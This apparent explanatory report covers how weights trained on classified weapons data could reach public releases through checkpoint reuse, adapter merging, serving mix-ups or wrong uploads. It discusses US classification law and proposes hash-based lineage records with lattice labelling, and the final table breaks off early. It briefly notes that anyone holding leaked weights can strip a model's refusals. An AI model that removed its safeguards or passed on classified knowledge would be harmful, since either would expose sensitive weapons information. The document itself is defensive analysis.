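# Keeping models trained on classified weapons data out of public releases: lineage records, hashes and the problem of merging

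## How could a model trained on weapons data end up in a public release?

A large language model is a program that predicts text using its weights, which are numbers learned in training. Training a model on secret documents changes its weights, and anyone who later has them may be able to extract part of what the documents contained. Governments have reason to want such training, since a model that has learned from weapons reports should answer weapons questions better than one trained only on public text. They also have reason to keep the resulting model from the public. This is hard because a file of weights trained on classified data looks like any other file of weights, and developers routinely copy, combine and reuse such files.

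Preventing a mix-up depends largely on record-keeping. For each saved model, the developer keeps a lineage record of which models and data it came from and how it was produced. Weapons laboratories publish little about how they do this, so most public evidence comes from openly published models and comparable controls in other fields.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, periodically saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that engineers can resume after a crash and compare stages of training. The long first run on general text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the base model's weights,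 for a much shorter time and on a narrower collection of text, such as naval maintenance manuals.

Full fine-tuning alters all the weights and yields a new file as large as the old one. A cheaper method leaves the base model alone and trains a small set of extra weights on top of it, an adapter. Nearly all adapters for language models are low-rank adapters, or LoRAs. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers (matrices), and a LoRA changes one such matrix as follows:

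W_new = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here W is a matrix of the base model, with d_out rows and d_in columns. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so their product B·A has the same shape as W and the two add entry by entry. The developer chooses the rank r, a small whole number that is often 8 or 16, and the constant α, which scales the change. Dividing α by r keeps the size of the change roughly steady when the developer tries another rank. Training changes only A and B and leaves W fixed. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

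A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while the adapter matrices A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 between them, 128 times fewer. An adapter that covers two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers has about 8.4 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 17 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a base model of 7 billion weights. At that size, someone could send an adapter trained on classified reports as an email attachment.

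A developer can keep the adapter in its own file and have the serving program add its effect during each computation. Or the developer can add the adapter's change to the weights once, save W_new in place of W, and discard A and B. This is the simplest kind of merge, which means combining weights by arithmetic into one model. To weaken the adapter's effect, the developer can multiply its change by a merge coefficient, such as 0.5, before adding it.

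### Why the file gives no sign of its history

A small example shows how merging an adapter can hide evidence of further training. Let the base matrix W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let a rank-1 adapter with α = 1 have a B with entries 1 and 2 and an A with entries 0.1 and 0.2. The product B·A has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), so the merged matrix has rows (1.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.4). Anyone who has both the base and merged matrices can subtract one from the other to recover the change. Someone who has only the merged matrix cannot tell that 0.4 of the 1.4 came from the adapter. Even the recovered change shows only that somebody trained the model further, not which documents they used.

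Real files are larger than this but have almost the same kind of contents. A weights file lists a name, a shape, a number format and the values for each matrix. Developers can attach notes, such as the name of the base model, but these are optional text and can be lost when someone converts, merges or renames the file. The file does not include the training documents. A scanner that searches outgoing files for classification markings or code words can catch a classified paper, which has its marking on the page, but it would pass a file of weights trained on that paper.

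Questioning the model is a better test, though a limited one. The examiner has to know what to ask and needs access to the classified answer to recognise it. A model may refuse, or answer only when a question is phrased a certain way, so a clean result shows only that these questions did not elicit classified information.

A model trained on classified data is harder to tell apart from a public model when an agency builds it from one. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes a product for fine-tuning models inside classified systems and air-gapped ones, which have no connection to outside networks. These include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once an agency has fine-tuned all of such a model's weights, or merged an adapter into them, the result has the same matrix names, shapes and file size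 as the public version.

### Four routes for a mistake

Of the possible routes, reusing a classified checkpoint as a starting point can affect the most models. Developers seldom begin from random weights when they already have a good model. If a company fine-tunes a copy of its model on classified material and the copy also gets better at physics problems, a colleague may choose that checkpoint for the next public model because of its test scores. A script that restarts an interrupted run from the newest checkpoint in a folder could also load the classified one by mistake. Every model trained from that checkpoint then has a classified ancestor, meaning a classified artifact (any saved item, such as a dataset, checkpoint, adapter or merged model) somewhere in its history. Further training on harmless text changes the weights but does not guarantee that the classified knowledge is gone. Classified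 knowledge can also reach a public model that shares no weights with the classified one, if a team trains the public model on practice answers that the classified model wrote and those answers contain it.

Weights trained on classified data can enter a release through merging. For example, separate teams train adapters for programming, chemistry and long documents, and someone merges them into a single release. The recipe for the merge is a list of file names and coefficients, and one wrong entry can add an adapter trained on classified data. Adapters trained for the same base model produce weight changes of the same shape, so the merge runs without an error. How much of the unwanted adapter's knowledge the released model retains depends on the coefficient and on the other adapters in the merge.

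A serving error can expose a classified model to the public without creating a new file. To save memory, a server can hold one base model and apply a different adapter for each customer, which it selects by name. If a public user's request is tagged with the wrong name, that user will be talking to the classified version. The weights don't leave the server, so the damage is limited to the answers given before someone notices. Those answers may still amount to a spill, the term for classified information reaching a person or system not cleared for it.

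The simplest mistake is copying or uploading the wrong file, and with an open-weight release it is the hardest to undo. A developer with fifty adapters in one folder, several of them with names like "v3-final", could easily publish the wrong one, and so could an automatic job that mirrors the folder to a public site. Anyone who downloads the file can question the model without limit, without the developer's filters, and can train away its refusals.

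All four mistakes can happen only if the classified weights, or something derived from them, are on a system where people do public work. A typing mistake will not release weights that stay on an air-gapped network, but they can get out if someone deliberately transfers a model whose record wrongly lists it as unclassified. The model may also never have been on a classified network, because the developer trained it on ordinary machines and nobody noticed that some of the training data was classified.

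According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, did not expect the classified information to become public, because the military would use versions made only for itself. He was mainly worried that one model serving the whole Defense Department could give staff information above their clearance, which would be the same serving error inside the government. His reassurance about the public holds as long as the military versions stay separate, which the records and checks are meant to ensure.

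### How far training on classified data has gone

Most of what is publicly known concerns models that read classified material rather than models trained on it. When an analyst pastes a secret report into a prompt, the model's weights don't change, so a copy of them would contain nothing from the report, although stored conversations would. Training on the report does change the weights, so a copy could contain information from it.

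The use of AI models to read classified data is now well established. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The weapons laboratories have gone at least as far. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, describes how engineers used a commercial frontier model on air-gapped classified computers to help design a test vehicle called Aires Tide. An industry team spent most of a year getting the model to run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The licence included safeguards "specially configured" for national security work, which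 does not make clear whether anyone altered the weights. His account does not describe any training on weapons data.

Public reports describe training on classified data by commercial developers as a plan. MIT Technology Review reported it in March 2026, citing a US defence official who spoke on background, and the Pentagon did not comment before publication, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. A data centre accredited for classified projects would receive a copy of a company's model and pair it with classified data, which company staff would see only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the Pentagon meant to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed. Earlier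 contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. The press accounts describe what would go into the data centre but not what would happen to the trained copy afterwards, when it could be reused, merged or copied.

The "military-tuned" models reported in September 2026 were adapted for military users, which is not evidence that they were trained on classified data, so the reports do not show that the plan had gone ahead. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described officials' first experiences with government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, which she lists among its unclassified tools. These were the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, the Pentagon was opening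 to its military and civilian staff. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the OpenAI product had joined the tools approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. If a developer had trained one of these models on secret reports, putting it on an unclassified platform would have been a serving error of the kind described above.

Vincent also reported that about 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers, and that the department now wanted several suppliers at once. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so if training on classified data does begin, each supplier's model will need its own tuned copies, and there will be more files to track.

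The nearest thing to completed work comes from the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Shelby Owens of Sandia National Laboratories describes it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each hold data that they cannot easily share, and over about a year they built a prototype language model by federated learning, a way of training on data that stays where it is. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own data. At the end of each phase, software called NVFlare exchanges the three sets of weights and averages them into one. If the laboratories count equally, the arithmetic is

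w_shared = (w_Sandia + w_Los Alamos + w_Livermore) / 3

and every laboratory starts the next phase from w_shared. Each round is in effect a merge, with a coefficient of one third for each participant.

The method transfers weights because the data cannot be moved. Whether that protects the data depends on how much of it the weights retain, and the laboratories do not treat this as solved. Owens lists making sure that the model will not memorise or replicate the shared data as work still to do. The executives in charge also had to sign a memorandum of understanding on data management and the transfer of weights before the exchange. Owens does not identify the training data as classified. Si Hammond of NNSA told her that the agency "is going to need" a lasting ability to train models on its classified datasets, so that step is still to come. NNSA is preparing the computing for this. In June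 2026 it announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information at the level of Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Restricted Data is the category in US atomic energy law that covers nuclear weapon design and related information.

The Decoder and Engadget both report that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the training data, but neither says who would own the trained weights. A company that kept the weights after training would also keep whatever they had absorbed from the data, in its own storage and next to its public models. Some vendors do address ownership of the weights. Salesforce, according to Help Net Security, promises as a term of sale that organisations using its product retain ownership of their model weights, but the announcement doesn't name any agency that has used the product to train on classified data.

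The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies may help answer this question. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. All four agreements contain a clause on two-way information sharing. But the government blacked out much of the text, and the pages include only one contract for deployment on a classified network, OpenAI's.

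Even a clause in the released files may not be in force. One amendment includes a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The ownership of tuned weights should count as unsettled until someone can point to a signed clause that assigns them.

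There is no publicly known case of a public release containing weights trained on classified data. This is weak evidence of safety because, as far as outsiders can tell, such training has barely begun, so few models could have leaked. An agency that discovered such a release would also have good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell everyone with a copy of the file what to look for.

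## Are weights trained on classified data themselves classified?

Officials wrote the American classification rules with documents in mind. Neither of the two main texts mentions model weights, but their definitions are broad enough to cover weights that can reproduce a secret passage. The rules for nuclear weapons data go further, barring anyone from publishing material that might contain such data until the Department of Energy has reviewed it. The least settled case is a model that was trained on other kinds of classified data but, as far as anyone can tell, has not disclosed any of it.

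### The two legal regimes

Most American secrets fall under President Obama's (2009) order *Classified National Security Information*, usually cited as Executive Order 13526. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and only if it falls into a listed category such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

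Someone who later uses the information in a new document copies the existing markings instead of making this decision again. This is called derivative classification, which the order defines as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. An author who draws on several sources must list them and apply the longest period of secrecy among them.

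The official who classifies information under the order normally sets a date or event that ends its secrecy, in most cases no more than 25 years ahead. Records of permanent historical value become unclassified automatically at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt some information, including anything that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The official who classified the information can declassify it earlier, as can a successor, a supervisor or someone with delegated authority.

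Nuclear weapons information comes under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead. The Act gives the Department of Energy authority over this information throughout the government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced the current regulations. The regulations, usually cited as 10 CFR Part 1045, appear under the same title in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Restricted Data means "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium, or using it to generate energy.

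New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data from the start, even if nobody has marked it, until the Director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The Director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Information that private people generate without a government contract can become Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing.

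No date or event automatically declassifies Restricted Data, even when it appears in a document with ordinary secrets that do expire. Only authorised people in the Department of Energy can declassify a document marked as containing it. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, can't be automatically declassified either. It mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and the Energy and Defense departments control it jointly.

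The Department of Energy's regulations on nuclear classification, Part 1045, may expire in July 2031. *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published on 29 May 2026, set that expiry date unless the department extends the regulations. The department promised to withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act would still make weapons data secret, but the department would need new procedures for reviewing it.

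### How the definitions apply to weights

A weights file has no sentences for a reviewer to mark, but both regimes define secrets by their content, whatever the medium. Obama's order defines information as any knowledge that someone can communicate, "regardless of its physical form or characteristics". The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information.

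A model fine-tuned on a secret report may repeat a paragraph when someone types the paragraph's opening words. The weights then reveal the paragraph, even though nobody could find it by opening the weights file. A compressed copy of the report is also unreadable until a program unpacks it, but it is still a copy. The weights still reveal protected information if the model never repeats the wording but gives the correct figure when asked, because Part 1045 protects facts and knowledge as well as wording.

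Derivative classification is harder to apply to weights. Training could count as generating classified information "in new form", but the order requires the person who reproduces, extracts or summarises the information to mark it. Unlike someone writing a summary, a developer training a model does not know which facts from the source material end up in it.

The hardest case is a model that was trained on a secret report but has disclosed nothing from it in any test. Training on the report changed the weights, but that change does not necessarily amount to disclosure, since the model may have learned only the report's layout or the spelling of its technical terms.

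The size of the change does not settle the question either. A 17-megabyte adapter takes up as much space as more than 5,000 pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. Models do not store text this way, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much an adapter retains, but an adapter's small size is no reason to assume that it cannot hold a report, or a secret that consists of a single number.

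The rules for weapons data cover matter that "potentially contains" Restricted Data as well as matter that does contain it. Until a qualified person has reviewed such matter, its holder must protect it at the highest level of classified information it might contain. Anyone who intends to release it publicly must first have it reviewed by the Energy Department's Office of Classification or another authorized department official. These duties apply to companies as well as agencies. Part 1045 does not mention AI, so a developer could dispute that it covers weights, but would have to argue that weights trained on a weapons report could not even potentially contain any of it.

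Obama's order has no equally clear presumption. Officials may not classify information under it if there is significant doubt about the need, but that rule concerns whether a fact should be secret. With weights, the fact is already secret and the doubt is about whether the file contains it. The order does not assign the burden of proof in that situation.

Under both regimes, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, even if the release was accidental. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature. By the same logic, a weapons scientist who recognised a secret in a public model's answer could not say so publicly.

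### The case for automatic inheritance

The simplest policy is to give weights the highest classification of anything in their training data, and to pass that level on to anything made from them. Because this requires no judgement about what a model has learned, a script can apply the label when training begins, and two laboratories with the same data will assign the same level. People summarising secret papers do much the same when they copy the markings forward without asking how much of each paper is in the summary. A label that is too high wastes money and causes inconvenience, but one that is too low may lead the developer to publish a file that nobody can recall.

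But automatic inheritance can classify far too much. If a developer trains a programming assistant on a million documents and one is a misfiled Restricted Data report, a strict rule makes the whole model Restricted Data, with no expiry date, and only the Department of Energy can release it. Both regimes prohibit officials from using classification to prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection. Permanently labeling every model with one stray file in its history, without ever examining the models, would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition.

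The label on the weights also depends on the labels on the data, which may be unreliable. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a panel at the 2026 NLIT Summit, a conference for IT and cybersecurity staff from the Energy Department's national laboratories. Lee writes that the laboratories' classified archives contain decades of data that people tagged by hand, tagged to standards that have since changed, or never tagged. He adds that classification guidance is often incomplete and differs between laboratories. Lee works for a contractor, ShorePoint, so this is not an official statement by the laboratories. But if he is right, the same report could carry different labels at two sites, and so could models trained on it.

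The Pentagon hopes software can improve its classification labels. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had signed a memorandum ordering a small-scale deployment, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the single digital reference for all of the department's original classification decisions. In an August notice to industry, officials had blamed manual methods for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the backlog of paper records at about 140 million pages. The rollout was under way by late November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

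A single reference could help developers apply inheritance by letting a program check documents against it before training. But one wrong entry could mislabel many datasets and every model trained on them. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification but might also produce it faster. The reference would have limited authority over weapons data, because only the Energy Department can make the initial decision that information is Restricted Data.

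Inheritance, which gives a model the highest classification level in its training data, can also set the level too low. Some facts are unclassified separately but classified in combination. Under Part 1045, for example, the presence of a material at a named Energy Department site is generally unclassified. If an unclassified shipping record also shows that a certain weapon part came from that site, someone who combined the two facts might learn what the part is made of, which could be classified. A model trained on documents containing both facts could make the same connection, but inheritance would label it unclassified.

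Both regimes recognize that unclassified items can become classified when combined. Under Obama's order, officials may classify a compilation if it reveals an association that meets the standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal. The Code of Federal Regulations separates two cases. Classification by association applies when particular facts, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement. Classification by compilation applies when a large collection of similar items becomes sensitive because of how the items were selected or arranged, or because the collection is so complete. A model trained on a laboratory's entire unclassified archive could raise either issue. Copying the documents' labels to the model would miss both, so someone has to examine the collection as a whole or what the model can do with it.

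### The case for reviewing what the model can disclose

The alternative is to base the classification on what the trained model can reveal. This is closer to the wording of Part 1045, under which matter is declassified once an appropriate authority determines that it no longer contains or reveals classified information. A review could lead to declassification of the programming assistant that had one misfiled report in its training data. It could also identify a model that was trained only on unclassified documents but became sensitive because it combined them.

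Existing review methods depend on the reviewer being able to read the item. When a member of the public asks for a classified document, the Energy Department goes through it line by line and removes the portions that are still secret. Weights can't be read this way, and nobody can remove one fact by deleting the weights that hold it, because each fact is spread across many weights that also hold other facts. The reviewer has to question the model instead and infer from its answers what the weights contain.

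Questioning a model gives only statistical assurance that it will not disclose secrets. If examiners ask n questions, chosen at random from those that users would ask, and the true rate of disclosure is p, the chance that no answer contains a secret is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean answers the examiners can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean answers, the rate could still be 0.03 per cent, or 300 disclosures in a million questions. This bound assumes random questions, but an adversary such as a foreign weapons laboratory would try the most promising phrasings.

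Examiners cannot test every combination of unclassified facts, because 2,000 facts form nearly 2 million pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three. They can test the combinations they already suspect.

Finding qualified reviewers would also be difficult. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people may classify documents containing Restricted Data only in subjects where they have expertise, and they must rely on a classification guide, a bulletin or a source document marked portion by portion. A model trained across a laboratory's work may need several reviewers. If no guidance applies, the question goes to the Director of the Office of Classification, who has 90 days to announce an initial decision. Meanwhile, the holder must protect the item at least as Secret Restricted Data. If the decision took the full 90 days, a team that retrains its model every week would have about a dozen newer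 versions by then.

Review therefore cannot easily replace inheritance as the everyday rule, though it can correct the inherited level. For weapons data, it is sensible to give the weights the highest level of their sources when training begins, and to lower it only if the Energy Department decides, after review, that they can be released. Part 1045 similarly requires protection at the highest potential level before review.

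The department also has a category that would suit checkpoints. Staff may mark a draft as a working paper, at the highest classification level it might contain, without consulting someone trained in classification. They need a formal review only when the draft leaves the group that made it, when they have kept it for more than 180 days, or when they file it permanently. If the department treated checkpoints this way, a laboratory could delete most of them without reviewing them.

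This procedure would miss a model that becomes sensitive by combining only unclassified sources. A developer would have to decide in advance which unclassified collections, such as a complete set of reports on one weapons programme, need review.

### What official guidance covers

The most direct federal guidance on classified information and AI comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification under the executive order. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for such information. An agency that followed this rule would train on classified documents only inside an accredited system. The notice does not address whether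 the resulting weights are classified.

The ISOO notice distinguishes "open" AI systems, which may change their "internal parameters" in response to new information, from "closed" ones, which stay the same unless a developer changes them. A model that a laboratory had trained on secret reports and then frozen would be a closed system, although it might be able to reproduce the reports. ISOO advises agencies to consult their information security and classification staff about what each system can do, which leaves agencies to decide for themselves whether weights are classified. The notice is also a weak guide for weapons data because it cites the executive order among its authorities but not the Atomic Energy Act.

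The Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity guide of July 2025 "does not delve into classification differences", except to say that systems used in missions involving Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, must follow existing policies (DoD, 2025). The guide does recommend something close to a review of disclosures. System owners should evaluate what their AI systems produce, at least at each re-authorisation, to determine whether a system needs a different impact level. But an impact level sets the security controls around a system and does not classify the model inside it. If a copy of the weights left the system, the impact level would not go with it, and the next holder would have to know where the copy came from.

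### Who owns a model trained on several laboratories' secrets

The NLIT panel also discussed who owns a model trained or fine-tuned on classified data from several laboratories. Lee describes three parties with a claim: the laboratories that contributed the data, the platform operator that provided the computers, and the government office that paid for the work. He says current frameworks are poorly suited to determining who controls the model, who may use it, and what happens to it if the partnership changes.

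Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a prototype model by averaging their weights. Its developers have not publicly described the training data as classified, but the prototype shows how the classification of weights could become a practical problem. With this method, each laboratory ends up with a complete set of weights that reflects the other two laboratories' data. A laboratory that withdrew could return any documents it had received from the others, but it could not separate their contribution from its own copy of the weights.

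Ownership does not determine whether the weights are classified, since Restricted Data remains restricted whoever owns the file. It does affect who must keep the record and protect each copy, and who can ask for a review. Under the executive order, the official who classified the information, or that official's successor or supervisor, usually decides whether to declassify it, so a model trained on secrets from four agencies could need four decisions before release. For Restricted Data, the Energy Department alone decides, which simplifies release but leaves open who holds the copies until then. Lee advises leaders to settle ownership in contracts before building shared infrastructure, because changing the terms afterwards is much harder.

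## What does a lineage record hold, and how does it label every descendant?

Once a laboratory labels a set of weights Secret Restricted Data, every model made from those weights also needs the right label, including models that another team makes years later. Labelling them correctly requires complete lineage records and a fixed rule for computing a new artifact's label from its parents' labels.

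### Configuration management

Engineers who build aircraft or warheads use configuration management to keep track of thousands of parts and drawings, many of which look alike and change often. The first of its four elements, identification, gives each item a unique name, so that "v3-final" cannot mean two different adapters. Under change control, nobody alters an item until someone with authority has approved the change. The status account lists the existing versions, the approved changes and the location of each copy. In an audit, someone compares that account with the actual parts and files and investigates every difference.

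An audit of a model store is mainly a search for weights files that have no lineage record. The laboratory has to treat any such file as classified until someone finds out where it came from.

For American government systems, these tasks appear as numbered controls in SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide of July 2025 draws on the same controls, and that edition added a list for AI models as distinct from the computers that run them. The list for developing models includes an inventory of components (CM-8), change control (CM-3) and limits on who may make changes (CM-5), with an option to require approval from two people. It also includes a baseline configuration (CM-2), an agreed description of the system that people can compare with later versions.

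Two other controls in the guide come closer to lineage. SR-4 (provenance) calls for a record of where a component came from and what has happened to it since. AC-16 calls for security labels that stay attached to information while a system stores, processes or sends it. The guide also lists tainting (SI-20), which in SP 800-53 means planting data in a system so that the owner can tell if someone has taken it, not marking contaminated weights.

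The lists don't fully cover model weights. Provenance appears only among the controls for designing and acquiring an AI system, although most new checkpoints and adapters are created later, during development. Change control appears for development but not for deployment, when an operator may still swap adapters. The guide is advisory, and system owners choose which of its controls to apply. More broadly, Lee writes that the Risk Management Framework, the process the Pentagon and the laboratories use to authorise systems, was not designed for AI, and that its checklists don't cover models that continually retrain on classified data.

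The guide advises teams to keep models in a secure catalogue where others can find them and fine-tune them for new tasks. This saves money, but it could make mistakes more likely, because every engineer looking for a good starting point can find a classified checkpoint there. A catalogue is still safer than a set of private folders if every model needs a complete lineage record to enter and users cannot see entries above their clearance. The guide asks for access controls but does not make a lineage record a condition of entry.

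### The fields of a record

The record for a single artifact can be short. Suppose a developer merges two adapters into a public base model, one trained on public data and added at full strength, the other trained on Restricted Data and added with a coefficient of 0.3. The merged model's record would hold the model's hash, the hashes of its three parents, the type of operation (a merge), the two coefficients, the classification label, and the name of the person who approved the merge, with the date. The adapters' records would have the same fields, but their parents would include datasets, each with its own label.

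The record should identify files by hash because names are unreliable. A hash is a short value computed from the file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) lists the first 16 characters of the hash of each public adapter tested, so that other researchers can check whether they have the same file or one the owner has since replaced.

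Each record needs to list only the model's direct parents, because anyone can trace the full ancestry by going from record to record. The trace stops at a missing record, so a laboratory that deletes an old checkpoint has to keep the checkpoint's record. Otherwise, the record of a model trained from that checkpoint will list a parent hash that nobody can identify.

An auditor can use the merge coefficients to check the record, although the labelling rule ignores them. Merging is plain arithmetic, so an auditor who has the parents and the coefficients can repeat the merge and see whether the result matches the stored file, apart from rounding. A mismatch would expose a merge in which the developer used an adapter and left it out of the record. Repeating a training run takes far more compute and rarely gives identical weights, so an auditor checking one has to rely more heavily on the logs.

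The dataset labels are the weakest part, since the laboratories' archives are poorly tagged. Lee describes one possible remedy, the Trusted Data Format, an intelligence-community standard that embeds access rules in each data object. A training program could then read labels from the data instead of from a separate list. Adopting the format for old archives would mean re-tagging each object based on an authoritative classification decision.

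### Links that do not pass on weights

Many accounts of lineage count only inherited weights. The annotator instructions in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose open models, define a model as derived if its developer took another model's weights and trained, merged or quantized them (stored each weight with fewer bits to save memory). Under that definition, a model trained from scratch on a classified model's answers would have no parent.

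A lineage record for classified work needs "trained on the outputs of" as a type of link. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ways one artifact can shape another. A model can be fine-tuned or merged into a new one, but it can also write, label or filter the new model's training data, or rate its answers during training. The new model can also be trained to imitate the older one, which developers call distillation.

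Such links can arise by accident. Hong and colleagues found from Anthropic's technical report on its Claude 4 models that the company had inadvertently trained the initial version of Claude 4 on false material generated by Claude 3, and that the new model repeated it. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal this kind of link, a limitation that Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) acknowledge in *modelDNA* for their own ancestry-detection tool, so the lineage record may be the only evidence.

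Hong and colleagues also found that these chains can reach nine steps back from the finished model. Working by hand from published documents, they traced the ancestry of 15 model families and recorded 1,161 artifacts joined by 2,778 links. The map for one family, OLMo 3, has 681 artifacts. Their method allows links to be left out if the criteria are clear, and they stopped tracing wherever they reached a website, an online AI service or another large general-purpose model. That is reasonable for studying the industry, but in a search for classified ancestors an omitted link could be the one that matters, so the training software should record lineage automatically as each job runs.

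### The labelling rule

The rule for passing labels on is much older than language models. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) studied how a computer could keep secrets out of less secret files when programs copy and combine data. In a government system, each file's label has a level, from Unclassified to Top Secret, and a set of compartments, which restrict access by subject. Someone with a Top Secret clearance still cannot open a file in a compartment they have not been admitted to. For this purpose, Restricted Data can be treated as a compartment.

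For model weights, the rule works as follows:

1. Give each dataset a label, taken from its markings or from a classification guide.
2. When a job creates an artifact, collect the labels of everything it used, including datasets, checkpoints, adapters and any model whose outputs it trained on.
3. Give the new artifact the highest level among those labels and every compartment that appears in any of them.
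4. Write the label into the record before anyone can use the file. If an input has no label, assign the highest level and all compartments until someone establishes what it was.

With inputs whose levels are L₁ to Lₙ and whose sets of compartments are C₁ to Cₙ, the result is

label = (highest of L₁, …, Lₙ ; C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

where ∪ means that the sets are pooled. *Examples of Lattices*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, defines the combination of two labels in the same way. If a developer merges a Secret adapter in the Restricted Data compartment with a Top Secret adapter in a satellite compartment, the merged model is Top Secret in both compartments. Someone cleared for only one of the adapters may not use it. Laboratories that average their weights, as Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore did for their prototype, would face this problem if each contributed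 data from a different compartment.

Denning called the structure a lattice because any two labels have a single lowest label that covers both, and the rule assigns that label. She also showed that if each operation obeys the rule, any sequence of operations does too. A program can therefore label a model correctly by checking only its direct parents' labels, even if the classified data entered nine steps earlier.

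The label does not depend on how the inputs are combined, so an adapter merged with a coefficient of 0.01 passes on its label just as it would at full strength. Denning's reason for this rule was consistency. If adding two numbers could give a result with a lower label than one of them, anyone could declassify a secret by adding zero to it. Multiplying an adapter by a small coefficient is almost as easy to reverse as adding zero, since someone with the base model can subtract it from the merged model and scale up the difference, with some loss from rounding.

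Information can also pass through a choice. Denning's example is a program that sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, its value afterwards shows whether a was 0, even though the program never copied a. A developer who picks the best of 16 public checkpoints by their scores on a classified test creates a similar flow, but the choice can reveal at most 4 bits (log₂ 16) about the test. If a classified model decides which of a million public documents to keep for training, it makes a million yes-or-no decisions, which can reveal at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The real leak would normally be far smaller, but the limit is high enough that a model trained on the filtered documents should inherit the filter's label. A laboratory could reasonably exempt the choice of checkpoint if someone approves the exemption and the record includes it.

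The rule fails if a developer forgets to list an input. Denning describes systems that avoid this by giving the running program its own label. The program may read only files that its label covers, and may write only to files whose labels cover its own. A training cluster could similarly label each job according to every file it opened, listed or not. This would cause more over-labelling, since a job that opened a classified adapter only to measure its size would produce a classified result.

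Applied strictly, the rule can keep a label the same or raise it, but never lower it. Only a declassification decision can lower a label, and the record should show that decision as a separate event, with the hash of the exact file reviewed. Descendants of that file then inherit the new label, but its classified parents and any other models made from them keep theirs.

### An example with eight artifacts

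The table applies the rule to a small family of models. For simplicity, the Restricted Data is all at the Secret level.

| Artifact | How the developer made it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Base model trained on public text | Unclassified |
| A1 | Adapter trained on public data, on top of B0 | Unclassified |
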